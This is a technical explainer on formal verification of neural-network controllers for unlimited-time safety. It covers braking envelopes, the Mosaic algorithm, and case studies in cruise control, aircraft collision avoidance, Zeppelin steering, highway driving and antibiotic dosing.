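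For the cruise control, the converse also holds, according to a case analysis not taken from a publication. Suppose that in some state of J the network outputs an acceleration between −A and B that violates the requirement, and that the cycle lasts the full T seconds. Then either the gap closes completely during the cycle, or the cycle ends with the cars still approaching and a margin of zero or less, so even full braking cannot keep the gap from closing. Every state in J is also a possible initial state, so the contract is false for this network. The query therefore gives no false alarms for this envelope. Other envelopes can produce false alarms if they forbid some safe actions or if their invariant includes states that the network never reaches.

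The full requirement covers gaps and speeds far beyond anything in the training data, so Teuber and colleagues let the user restrict each variable to a range. For their cruise-control networks, they chose gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, with T = 0.1 and A = B = 100. In the model, a test after each cycle discards every run that has left these ranges, so the guarantee ends once the gap exceeds 100, even if the cars later come closer again. The output also has a range. If the network can produce accelerations outside it, the guarantee covers them only after clipping, which two extra ReLU units can do.

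### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to feed-forward networks, in which data flows from input to output without loops. Their activation functions, the fixed functions applied after each layer's multiplication and addition, must be piecewise Noetherian. A Noetherian function is a polynomial in a finite list of analytic functions. The derivatives of the functions on the list must be polynomials in those functions and their inputs. For example, the sigmoid σ qualifies because σ' = σ(1 − σ). "Piecewise" means the activation function may use different formulas in different regions, as ReLU does. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

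| Class of network | Examples of activation functions | Can an algorithm always decide the query? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes |
| Piecewise linear | leaky ReLU, hard tanh, max pooling | yes |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | yes |
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, tanh, GELU | not for the whole class |

The positive answers assume that J and the monitor are formulas of real arithmetic. If the network is piecewise polynomial, κ is also such a formula, and quantifier elimination can decide the query in principle, but a network with hundreds of units needs faster methods.

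Teuber and colleagues make no claim about decidability for the Noetherian class. The class includes sine, and arithmetic with sines is undecidable, so no algorithm can handle the whole class. This argument is not from their paper, and it does not show whether the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks. The soundness theorem still applies to those networks, so if a sound tool answers the query, the guarantee follows.

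The method thus depends on the mathematical form of the network's activation functions, but nobody has to interpret the weights.

### Where envelopes come from

An engineer can prove an envelope by hand in KeYmaera X, as in the cruise-control example, or take one from the literature. For their study of aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues reused the envelope and loop invariant from the existing verification of ACAS X.

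CESAR constructs envelopes automatically. The user supplies the differential equations, the possible actions and the safety condition, and leaves blank both the invariant and the condition for each action. One of Kabra and colleagues' examples is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. CESAR fills in three conditions:

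```
invariant:     e − p > v²/(2B)
accelerating:  e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
braking:       true
```

For a train at 20 metres per second with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, the invariant requires more than 200 metres of free track. Accelerating for another second requires more than about 230 metres.

To find these conditions, CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller and an environment that tries to cause a violation. The best possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can always prevent one. The control loop makes this set hard to compute, so CESAR begins with a controller that picks one action and keeps it. Repeated braking has the same effect as continuous braking, so the loop reduces to one continuous motion. CESAR solves the equations of that motion and eliminates quantifiers to get the invariant. An action is then allowed if one cycle of it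 ends inside the invariant.

Some systems cannot stay safe with a single action. A robot in an L-shaped corridor, for example, may have to move left and then turn down at the corner. CESAR handles such cases by letting the controller switch actions a limited number of times. A limited number of switches is not enough for a car that must circle a race track at constant speed, because it has to keep steering forever.

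Kabra and colleagues also require that every state in the invariant permits at least one action. An envelope without this property would be useless for VerSAILLE, because every network fails the requirement wherever no action is allowed.

CESAR took 14 to 49 seconds on each of eight benchmark problems, and KeYmaera X confirmed every result. Six of the envelopes were optimal, meaning that no solution has a larger invariant or, with the same invariant, more permissive conditions. The researchers ran the optimality tests by hand. The differential equations in the other two problems have no solution that CESAR can use, so it relies on automatically generated differential invariants, which may exclude some safe states. Quantifier elimination limits how complex a problem CESAR can handle.

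The optimality argument for the train compares braking with any other way of driving. Accelerating never helps the train stop in time, so if braking alone cannot save it, no other strategy can. To formalize such arguments, Kabra and colleagues put two copies of the system into one dL formula. One copy always takes the action thought to be best, while the other may take any action. Proving the formula shows that if the first copy starts at least as safe as the second by some numerical measure, it remains so. Such a proof already establishes that one way of acting is at least as safe as another, although for simple actions and not a trained network.

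A larger invariant protects more starting states, but it also requires the network to act correctly in more states. The cruise-control invariant leaves out some safe states, such as a gap of 1 metre that is growing at 10 metres per second, which a larger invariant could include.

The policy must also permit the kind of actions the network outputs. The train envelope allows exactly two acceleration values, so it fits a network that chooses between two commands, but a network that outputs values in between would violate the monitor almost everywhere. A similar problem arises when a tool finds only a single safe strategy. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) prompts a language model to propose a control strategy that works, "not necessarily the optimal or most general one". Such a strategy can be proved safe, but a network trained for comfort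 or energy use is unlikely to match it.

Mitsch proposes extracting an envelope from the network itself. The tool Fanoos computes the outputs a network can produce for a given region of inputs, or the inputs that lead to a given kind of output. These descriptions become the envelope's conditions, and a theorem prover checks whether the resulting policy is safe. Mitsch presents this as a research challenge because finding descriptions that are both accurate and provably safe requires close integration of the two kinds of tool.

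Without an envelope, VerSAILLE has no monitor to check the network against. The network's inputs and outputs must also match the envelope's variables. The cruise-control network meets this condition because it receives the gap and the relative speed as numbers. A network that steers directly from camera images receives pixels instead, and an envelope about gaps and speeds doesn't constrain them until someone adds a model of how the images depend on the scene.

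## How is the requirement checked on a network with hundreds of neurons?

The network's safety now depends on whether any input satisfies the query `J ∧ ¬monitor`. Standard network verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou cannot accept this query, for two reasons.

They accept only linear constraints, which limit sums of variables multiplied by fixed coefficients. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise bases its specification language on linear real arithmetic. The restriction suits ReLU networks because fast, well-understood methods can solve linear constraints on an affine piece of the network. The braking requirement, however, contains the nonlinear terms v², a² and va.

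The verifiers also take queries in a fixed format, with a list of input conditions that must all hold, followed by a list of alternatives for the output. The braking requirement doesn't fit this format because it mixes "and" and "or" freely, and its inequalities combine inputs with outputs. The queries that Teuber and colleagues derived for aircraft collision avoidance contain up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

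Sometimes a designer can choose a requirement that is linear from the start. In the antibiotic controller of Sirman and colleagues, the peak concentration that a dose causes is proportional to the dose, so the condition "current concentration plus the new peak stays below the limit" is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq shows that this condition keeps the patient's concentration below the limit for unlimited time. A linear requirement for the car would have to exclude some safe states or actions, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

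Teuber and colleagues instead developed Mosaic, an algorithm that breaks a polynomial query into linear ones and then corrects the resulting errors. Their tool N³V (NCubeV in its code repository) implements Mosaic for ReLU networks.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows what the algorithm has to do. The example and its calculations are not taken from a publication. The network brakes harder the faster the gap closes and the smaller the gap is:

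```
a = min(5, max(0, −0.5v − 0.1p))
```

Two ReLU units are enough to build it. With z = −0.5v − 0.1p, the units are h₁ = max(0, z) and h₂ = max(0, z − 5), and the output is a = h₁ − h₂. Each unit is either active or zero, which gives four combinations. The unit h₂ cannot be active alone, since z > 5 implies z > 0, so three affine pieces remain:

| Active units | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | v ≥ −0.2p | a = 0 |
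| h₁ | −0.2p − 10 < v < −0.2p | a = −0.5v − 0.1p |
| h₁ and h₂ | v ≤ −0.2p − 10 | a = 5 |

Let B = 5 and T = 0.1, and let the gap range up to 100 metres. The invariant J is then 10p > v². Where the network outputs 5, it brakes fully, which the monitor always allows. Where it outputs 0, the monitor requires 10p + v > v². If the gap is opening, this follows from J. If the gap is closing, the speed in this region is at most 0.2p, and hence at most 20, so v² − v is at most 4.2p, which is less than 10p.

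In the middle region the gap is closing and is still closing at the end of the cycle, so the monitor only requires a positive stopping margin after the cycle. Inserting the formula for a into this condition eliminates the output. A violation is a solution of

```
10p > v²  ∧  10p − v² + (1 + 0.1v + 0.02p)(0.975v − 0.005p) ≤ 0
```

in the middle region. One solution is p = 6.5, v = −8. The margin there is 65 − 64 = 1, so the car can still stop. The network outputs 4 − 0.65 = 3.35, while the monitor demands more than about 4.36. After one cycle the gap is 6.5 − 0.8 + 0.01675 ≈ 5.717 metres and the closing speed is 8 − 0.335 = 7.665 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 7.665²/10 ≈ 5.875 metres, about 16 centimetres more than the car has.

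The violations form a thin strip along the edge of J, at gaps below about 19 metres. At a gap of 6.5 metres, the strip covers only closing speeds between about 7.90 and 8.06 metres per second, so random tests would rarely hit it.

### The steps of Mosaic

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many affine pieces to list by hand, and most of them are irrelevant to safety. Mosaic uses linear approximations to find the pieces that might contain a violation, then uses exact arithmetic only on those.

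**Bounding the curved constraints.** Mosaic uses a procedure called OVERT to enclose each polynomial expression between piecewise linear bounds. For speeds v between −9 and −7, for example, v² lies between −16v − 64 and −16v − 63. The state is therefore certainly in J if 10p > −16v − 63, and certainly outside J if 10p ≤ −16v − 64. At each speed, a 10-centimetre range of gaps remains undecided. Mosaic adds these two implications to the query and keeps the original constraint.

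**Splitting the input space.** Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, called *azulejos* after the Portuguese tiles, each described by linear inequalities. A solver for propositional logic generates combinations of true and false inequalities, and an arithmetic solver discards the impossible ones. For each region, Mosaic collects all the unsafe outputs into one list of alternatives, so that each query has the format standard verifiers expect.

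The usual method for such formulas, DPLL(T), would produce a separate query for every unsafe combination of inputs and outputs, so the verifier would repeatedly compute the network's possible outputs for the same inputs. In an illustration by Teuber and colleagues, seven unsafe areas lie above three input regions, and Mosaic needs three queries instead of seven.

The verifier nnenum receives each query without its polynomial constraints. It returns every region of the tile in which the network is affine and a violation of the linear constraints exists, along with the network's affine formula on that region. In the example, the formula on the middle region is a = −0.5v − 0.1p.

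**Checking the candidates exactly.** Some candidates are false alarms caused by the linear bounds. For example, the state p = 4.85, v = −7 lies in the undecided band, and braking at the network's 3.015 cannot prevent a crash from there. But 10p is 48.5 and v² is 49, so the state is outside J and the requirement does not apply to it. To remove such cases, Mosaic inserts the affine formula into the original polynomial constraints and passes the result to Z3. The resulting formula contains only the network's inputs as variables, as the condition for the middle region contained only p and v. Its size does not depend on the number of neurons.

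### Why the answer is reliable

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, meaning that it reports a violation within the chosen variable ranges if and only if one exists.

The check is sound only if no step discards a true violation. The added linear bounds hold throughout the variable ranges, so they do not change which points satisfy the query. The tiles and their constraints together cover exactly the original query. Omitting the polynomial constraints can only add candidates, and the verifier lists every candidate. The last step deletes a candidate region only if exact arithmetic shows that the region contains no violation.

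To be complete, the algorithm must also finish and report no false alarms. It finishes because a ReLU network has finitely many affine regions and real arithmetic is decidable, so the exact check can determine whether each region contains a violation. A candidate that survives this check is a real violation because it satisfies both the original polynomial constraints and the network's own formula.

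For one of the aircraft networks, linear bounds alone left false alarms, and only the exact check could complete the proof. The exact check can be slow. In the Zeppelin study, the researchers limited each check to four seconds, and the whole analysis took 4.1 hours. If a check times out, its region has to count as potentially unsafe, so the method remains sound but is no longer complete.

### What the check costs

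For a query with M inequalities and a network with N ReLU units and I inputs, the worst-case running time is on the order of

```
2^(M + N + 2^I)
```

Encoding the whole network as one formula for quantifier elimination would take 2^(M + 2^(N+I)) steps. For the cruise-control network, with N = 128 units and I = 2 inputs, that exponent is M + 2¹³⁰, compared with M + 132 for Mosaic. Mosaic removes the number of neurons from the double exponent, but not the number of inputs. Even 2¹³² steps would be far too many, but the method works because most units do not switch within a given tile.

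The splitting step has the largest effect on the aircraft queries. In the case with the most combinations, the query's logical structure permits 39 trillion conjunctions of linear constraints, an upper bound on what a simple rewriting method might produce. Mosaic reduced these to about 19,000 queries, using 78,500 calls to the arithmetic solver. Analyzing each of the eight aircraft networks took between about 17 minutes and five and a half hours on a laptop processor. For the smaller cruise-control network, Mosaic reduced 2,400 conjunctions to 20 queries.

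Tighter linear bounds remove more false alarms but also produce more tiles, so they do not always save time:

| Linear bounds | 128 units | 256 units | 256 units, retrained | False alarms, 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

For the original 256-unit network, the medium setting produced almost as many false alarms as using no bounds. Teuber and colleagues suspect that their simplification of OVERT's bounds sometimes loosens them, and they used the coarse setting for the rest of their analysis.

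Six general solvers also received the cruise-control query, with the whole 256-unit network as one formula. On both the original and the retrained version, dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had no answer after 12 hours, and Mathematica ran out of memory. Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. N³V settled the two queries in 87 and 124 seconds. Since N³V also uses Z3 for the exact checks, the difference comes from how it divides the problem.

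The largest networks in the 2024 study had 270 ReLU units, in six layers of 45. Other work on properties of a network's whole input range had reached about 100 units, and comparable proofs covering unlimited time had reached about 30. Some verifiers could then handle hundreds of thousands of units, but they checked only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs.

### Comparison with bounded-time tools

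Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on the retrained cruise-control network, restricting the test to 0.009 percent of the states that N³V had covered. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no conclusion in any configuration tried. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving.

A closed-loop tool could in principle give an unlimited guarantee by showing that no trajectory leaves J during a cycle. The researchers tried this with NNV, which supports only linear constraints, so they had to replace J with a smaller region with straight edges. With one choice of settings, NNV accepted the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3 metres. With the same settings, it also accepted the original network, for which N³V had found violations. The approximation had removed the states near the edge of J, which is also where the two-neuron network's violations lie.

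### Larger networks and longer horizons in 2026

Bounded-time tools have become much faster since then. The algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, called CLIPPER, treats several control steps as one large function, computes bounds on a graphics processor, and splits the cases where the bounds are too loose. It handled 10 of 12 problems from a 2025 competition, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. None of the six tools handled the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. CLIPPER verified a cruise-control problem with six state variables over 50 time steps in half a second, while the other successful tools took 10 to 111 seconds. Its guarantees still cover only 10 to 50 steps of a discrete-time model.

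*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the successor to NNV, accepts more kinds of network, including those that process graphs and video. It also adds a probabilistic mode for problems where an exact analysis would take too long. A probabilistic result is not enough for VerSAILLE, whose induction fails if even one state in J violates the monitor.

The verifier α,β-CROWN comes closer to Mosaic's task. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), it accepts expressions that combine networks with products, powers and trigonometric functions, as well as conditions joined by "and" and "or". It works on boxes (products of intervals) and replaces every nonlinear operation on each box with linear bounds. For instance, a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from −1 to 1 has an output of at most (z + 1)/2. If the combined bounds don't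 prove the condition on a box, the tool cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it exceeds its time limit, it stops without a result.

Since J is not a box, one would check the statement "the state is outside J or the output satisfies the monitor" on a box containing J. Li and colleagues use the same reformulation for other safety conditions. If the tool verified this statement, VerSAILLE's soundness theorem would give a guarantee for unlimited time.

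A tool that uses approximate bounds would probably have trouble at the edge of J, though this argument does not come from a publication. For a closing car, the monitor allows almost nothing except full braking there, so even a correct network has no slack, and approximate bounds cannot confirm a condition that holds with no slack. The tool would keep splitting boxes at the edge until it ran out of time, unless the network outputs exactly B throughout a strip along the edge. Mosaic avoids this problem because its final check is exact.

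α,β-CROWN can also compute reachable states step by step, which gives guarantees for a limited time only. It can support unlimited guarantees when it verifies a condition that keeps the system inside a set, such as a barrier function. A barrier function is non-negative on a region of safe states and satisfies a condition on its derivative that allows the system to remain there. The stopping margin plays a similar role in the braking proof.

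*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. It extends the linear bounds to the network's derivatives and handles larger networks than earlier methods based on general solvers. A verified function shows that some choice of control keeps the system safe for unlimited time. Showing that a particular trained controller makes such choices still requires a check like the one against the monitor.

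Another way to cover runs of any length is to divide the states into finitely many cells, record which cells the system can reach from each one, and follow these transitions until no new cell appears. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) applies this idea to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the combined system has only two state variables, plus two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings.

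ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analyse a controller that acts continuously instead of using sample-and-hold control. In earlier analyses with fixed intervals, more frequent control had reduced the area that could be proved safe, because each additional step added approximation error. They replace the network in each cell with a linear formula and an error bound, and analyse the continuous motion directly. An open-loop verifier is again needed to confirm the error bounds, and some of these queries were difficult for existing tools. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method needs a description of the system with few state variables, even when the network receives images.

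## What has been proved and refuted about actual networks?

Since 2024, researchers have checked more than a dozen trained controllers against requirements that guarantee safety for unlimited time, and most failed. The safety proofs and refutations for cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance, Zeppelin steering and highway driving are based on dL. Two further applications from 2026, antibiotic dosing and a car in a crosswind, rely on general theorem provers instead.

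When a network fails, researchers can start simulations in the regions with violations that N³V lists, to see whether a crash follows.

### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained their cruise-control networks with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a network to earn more reward in simulation. The larger network has 256 ReLU units in four layers.

The larger network chose an unsafe acceleration on about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes in simulation. In one crash, the network made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. With the maximum braking of 100, the car could have stopped within a distance of 3.125. According to an unpublished calculation, the monitor accepts any braking above about 21.6 in that state, so moderate braking would have been enough.

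After retraining on the counterexamples, the network met the requirement everywhere except in a box where the gap is below 0.08 and the relative speed is between −2 and 0.1. The box covers less than a hundred-thousandth of the area of J, by another unpublished calculation, but a car that enters it could receive an unsafe command. The guarantee for unlimited time therefore applies to the network together with a backup controller that brakes fully inside the box. Full braking always satisfies the monitor, so this combination meets the requirement in every state of J within the chosen ranges. When Teuber and colleagues compare N³V with other tools, they list the retrained network as safe on the whole state space and do not mention the box.

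### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues tested networks that Julian and colleagues had developed to give this vertical advice. There is a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Each network has nine outputs, one per possible new advisory, and the highest output determines the advice.

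The safety proof for the envelope assumes that the pilot follows the advice. The aircraft must accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity or more for an ordinary advisory, and a third or more for a strengthened one, until it reaches the advised speed. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of the pilot's aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision. "Safe" in the table means that no advisory other than "clear of conflict" leads to a near mid-air collision if the encounter starts within the invariant.

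| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Time to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min |
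| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min |

The number of regions does not measure how often a network gives bad advice, because each region is one affine piece of the network and can be large or tiny.

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then reverses the advice and calls for a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although different advice would have avoided it. In another encounter, the pilot has already been told to strengthen the descent to 2,500 feet per minute, and the network leads the aircraft into a near collision by repeating that advice.

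Earlier studies proved these networks correct in some special cases and refuted their correctness in others. The refutation relied on approximations made by hand and listed unsafe points one at a time, so it did not show how far the unsafe areas extend. The newer analysis covers the whole input range for level flight.

The two positive results have important limits. Like Jeannin and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which signals that no manoeuvre is needed. A network that gives no warning when one is needed can therefore pass the check. The results also hold only for intruders in level flight. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found near collisions for both networks that had passed. In one case, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute after advising "do not climb". In these counterexamples, the advised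 speed is taken as relative to the intruder, which is one of two possible readings when the intruder is not flying level.

Jeannin and colleagues had already found unsafe advice in the original ACAS X, so the failures also do not show that the networks are worse than the design they were meant to replace.

### Steering a Zeppelin in gusty wind

The Zeppelin network had flown 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash before it was verified. Its safety model comes from earlier work on differential hybrid games, in which the wind is an opponent that tries to push the airship into an obstacle. Teuber and colleagues turned this game into a dL contract and proved it. They then trained a network for 1.4 million steps in a simulation with uniformly random turbulence.

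For obstacles with a circumference of 40, N³V confirmed violations in 72 regions. It also marked large parts of the input space as potentially unsafe, because the four-second limit on each exact check left some cases undecided. The main text of the 2024 paper calls the network "provably unsafe in large parts of the input space", while the appendix calls its actions there "potentially unsafe". The appendix is more accurate, because violations certainly exist but the marked area is only an upper bound on their extent.

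A rough, illustrative calculation shows why the test flight gave no warning. Suppose a crash requires eight gusts in a row, all from the most harmful tenth of the possible range. Any given sequence of eight gusts has a one in 100 million chance of meeting this condition, so a flight of 30,000 steps would almost certainly not include one that does. A real storm need not follow the simulation's probabilities, and the dL contract makes no assumption about them, since it limits only how strong the turbulence can be.

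### Highway driving

The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) dropped this assumption in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their case study, set for the ABZ 2025 conference, has a neural network driving a car on a simulated highway.

Their model has two cars of length L on a single lane, with speeds between zero and a limit V. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment. The network's car makes a decision at least every T seconds, and its brakes do not always deliver full power. Let b be the weakest braking it can count on and B the strongest braking of either car, both written as positive numbers. If the network's car is behind, with position xₑ and speed vₑ, and the front car has position xₒ and speed vₒ, the safety theorem requires at the start that the cars do not overlap and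 that

```
xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L  <  xₒ + vₒ²/(2B)
```

The left side is the point where the rear car stops when its brakes are at their weakest, plus one car length. The right side is the point where the front car stops when it brakes as hard as possible. If the controller also acts immediately at the start, the theorem guarantees that the envelope prevents a collision indefinitely. A matching theorem covers the case where the car controlled by the network is in front and may have to accelerate away from the car behind. KeYmaera X checked both proofs.

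The network outputs three scores, for braking, idling and accelerating, and the surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score. Braking is always allowed, but the other two actions require enough room. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, L is 5 metres, T is one second, and b and B are 5 metres per second squared. Idling is allowed if the cars' positions are more than 35 metres apart. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires more than 70 metres, because the rear car covers more ground before its next decision and also needs longer to stop.

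The original envelope chooses an acceleration directly, so Prebet and colleagues wrote a version that chooses it through three scores. They used differential refinement logic in KeYmaera X to prove that this version refines the original, so the safety theorem also holds for it. They then simplified the resulting requirement on the network and proved that the simpler requirement is equivalent under the stated assumptions.

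The simulator's supplied networks used commands that did not match the written specification, so the researchers trained two networks of their own. According to Prebet and colleagues, the larger one has 512 ReLU units, almost twice as many as any network in the 2024 study, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs with the simulator's default traffic. N³V nevertheless refuted both networks:

| | 512-unit network | 32-unit network |
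|---|---|---|
| Traffic during training | simulator default | frequent emergency braking |
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs | 0, in default traffic | 0, with braking traffic |
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |
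| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The 512-unit network could have avoided all 538 crashes in default traffic by braking. It had little opportunity to learn this, because the simulator's other cars follow a model developed for studying congestion and rarely brake hard. If 1,000 independent runs produce no crash, we can be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for the traffic and starting positions used in those runs. In a test where the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its weakest brakes, Prebet and colleagues recorded 996 crashes in 1,000 runs. All 1,000 runs began in states from which the car could have avoided the collision.

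For the 32-unit network, the researchers made the training harder. At least 80 percent of the runs began inside the invariant, and each of the other cars had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also simplified the task by assuming that the car's brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared. The network passed 1,000 test runs with braking traffic but still failed the proof. A few of the crashes in the table were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all of the network's crashes remained with finer steps.

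The counts in the table don't show which network is safer. A larger network has more affine pieces, the two checks cover different numbers of cars, and the number of crashes depends on where the simulations start. Both checks cover only driving behind another car. In the second check, the requirement also assumes that each additional car drives faster than the car behind it.

### Unlimited-time proofs without dL

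The 2026 proofs for the crosswind and dosing systems have the same basic structure as VerSAILLE. Daggitt and colleagues describe it in terms of a property ψ of the network N:

```
ψ(N)   and   for every function f:  ψ(f) → the system controlled by f is safe
```

A network verifier proves the first part and a theorem prover proves the second. In VerSAILLE, ψ requires the output to satisfy the monitor in every state of J.

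Daggitt and colleagues point out that the 2024 study used an argument on paper to connect the proof in KeYmaera X to the result from N³V. In their own framework, Vehicle, the user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and an assumption for the theorem prover. Vehicle supports Rocq, Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. These provers do not recheck Marabou's answer, so an error in Marabou could still invalidate the final result.

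**A car in a crosswind.** Daggitt and colleagues proved this example in all four provers. The car moves in discrete time steps. In each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes by its own velocity plus the wind. The network receives the latest sensor reading s and the previous reading s₀, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in velocity. The required property is

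```
|s| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |s₀| ≤ 3.25  →  |N(s, s₀) + 2s − s₀| < 1.25
```

The network must therefore stay within 1.25 of the simple rule s₀ − 2s. A calculation not taken from the publication shows why this is enough. If the sensors were perfect and the network followed the rule exactly, the car's position after the next step would equal the latest change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors of up to 0.25 can add up to 0.75, because the rule counts the latest reading twice and the previous one once. The network's deviation from the rule adds less than 1.25. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the middle, so the next reading is again within 3.25 and the same argument applies to every later step.

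The proof covers unlimited time, but only the car's positions at discrete time steps. Daggitt and colleagues note that differential equations would describe the car better.

**Antibiotic dosing.** Vancomycin can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The dosing network of Sirman and colleagues receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and it chooses a dose every 12 hours. The model of the body is continuous. A dose D given at time zero contributes the concentration

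```
C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))
```

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within the safe limit.

The proof in Rocq uses induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the interval between doses is at least the time to the peak, so the contributions from all earlier doses are already falling when the patient receives a new one. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next decision.

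Daggitt and colleagues verified a dosing network of the same size. Their proof files use kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30, so each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. A patient with a concentration of 20 may therefore receive up to about 241 units. No dose is allowed at the limit. But the network always outputs a positive number, so Sirman and colleagues require the output to be below a small threshold when the concentration is within 1 percent of the limit, and they treat such an output as zero.

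The guarantee concerns only overdoses. A controller that never gives medicine would satisfy it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections. The Rocq proof covers all patients whose rates kₐ and kₑ are positive and unequal, but each Marabou check covers one set of constants, so a patient with different constants requires a new check.

Under the published definitions, the theorem's total also includes only the doses that the controller has given. It excludes medicine already in the blood at the start, although that medicine influences the first decision. The same induction should extend to this medicine if its concentration is already falling, because the network measures the whole concentration before each dose.

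Proofs about continuous motion take considerable work in a general theorem prover. The dosing proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses around 200 definitions and results from mathematical libraries. Vehicle's specification language can express polynomial requirements like the one for braking. However, Daggitt and colleagues did not attempt the standard benchmarks that need such requirements, because nonlinear solvers do not yet support the file format needed to connect them to Vehicle.

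### How often does ordinary training produce a safe network?

The dL studies give results for twelve networks trained without counterexamples from the verifier: one for cruise control, eight for aircraft, one for the Zeppelin and two for highway driving. Ten failed. The two that passed are aircraft networks, and both gave unsafe advice when the intruder was not in level flight. The count excludes the smaller cruise-control network, because Teuber and colleagues report its running times but not whether it passed.

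These numbers do not give a general failure rate, because the eight aircraft networks share a design and the researchers trained the other four for their own case studies. A plausible common cause of the failures is that reinforcement learning improves a network's average reward in the situations it encounters, while the proof requires a safe action in every state of the invariant. Prebet and colleagues attribute the highway failures partly to dangerous situations occurring too rarely in training. More frequent emergency stops in training eliminated crashes in the 32-unit network's test runs, but violations remained.

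The networks that passed in 2026 had easier requirements or training aimed at meeting them. Daggitt and colleagues included the safety property in the training objective for their dosing network. They did not use Vehicle to train the crosswind network, but it only has to approximate a linear rule to within 1.25 for every input. The braking requirement has no such tolerance at the edge of J, where a closing car must brake fully. This comparison is not from a publication and rests on only a few cases.

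Teuber and colleagues would like to apply their method to more systems, but they say they are currently held back because few neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time are available.

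## What can be done with a network that fails the proof?

If a network violates the requirement, an engineer can check its actions while it runs, retrain it, or patch it in the regions where it fails. A runtime check gives a guarantee immediately, but a second controller sometimes takes over. A retrained or patched network can run alone only after a new verification succeeds.

### Checking each action at run time

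The monitor derived from the envelope is simple arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it in every control cycle. For the cruise control, the complete controller is then

```
a⁺ := network(p, v);   if monitor(p, v, a⁺) then a := a⁺ else a := B
```

This is an instance of the simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes an advanced controller, typically a black box, that drives as often as possible, and a decision module that switches to a simpler, safety-centred controller when the situation becomes critical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the same idea to learning agents and calls the wrapper a shield.

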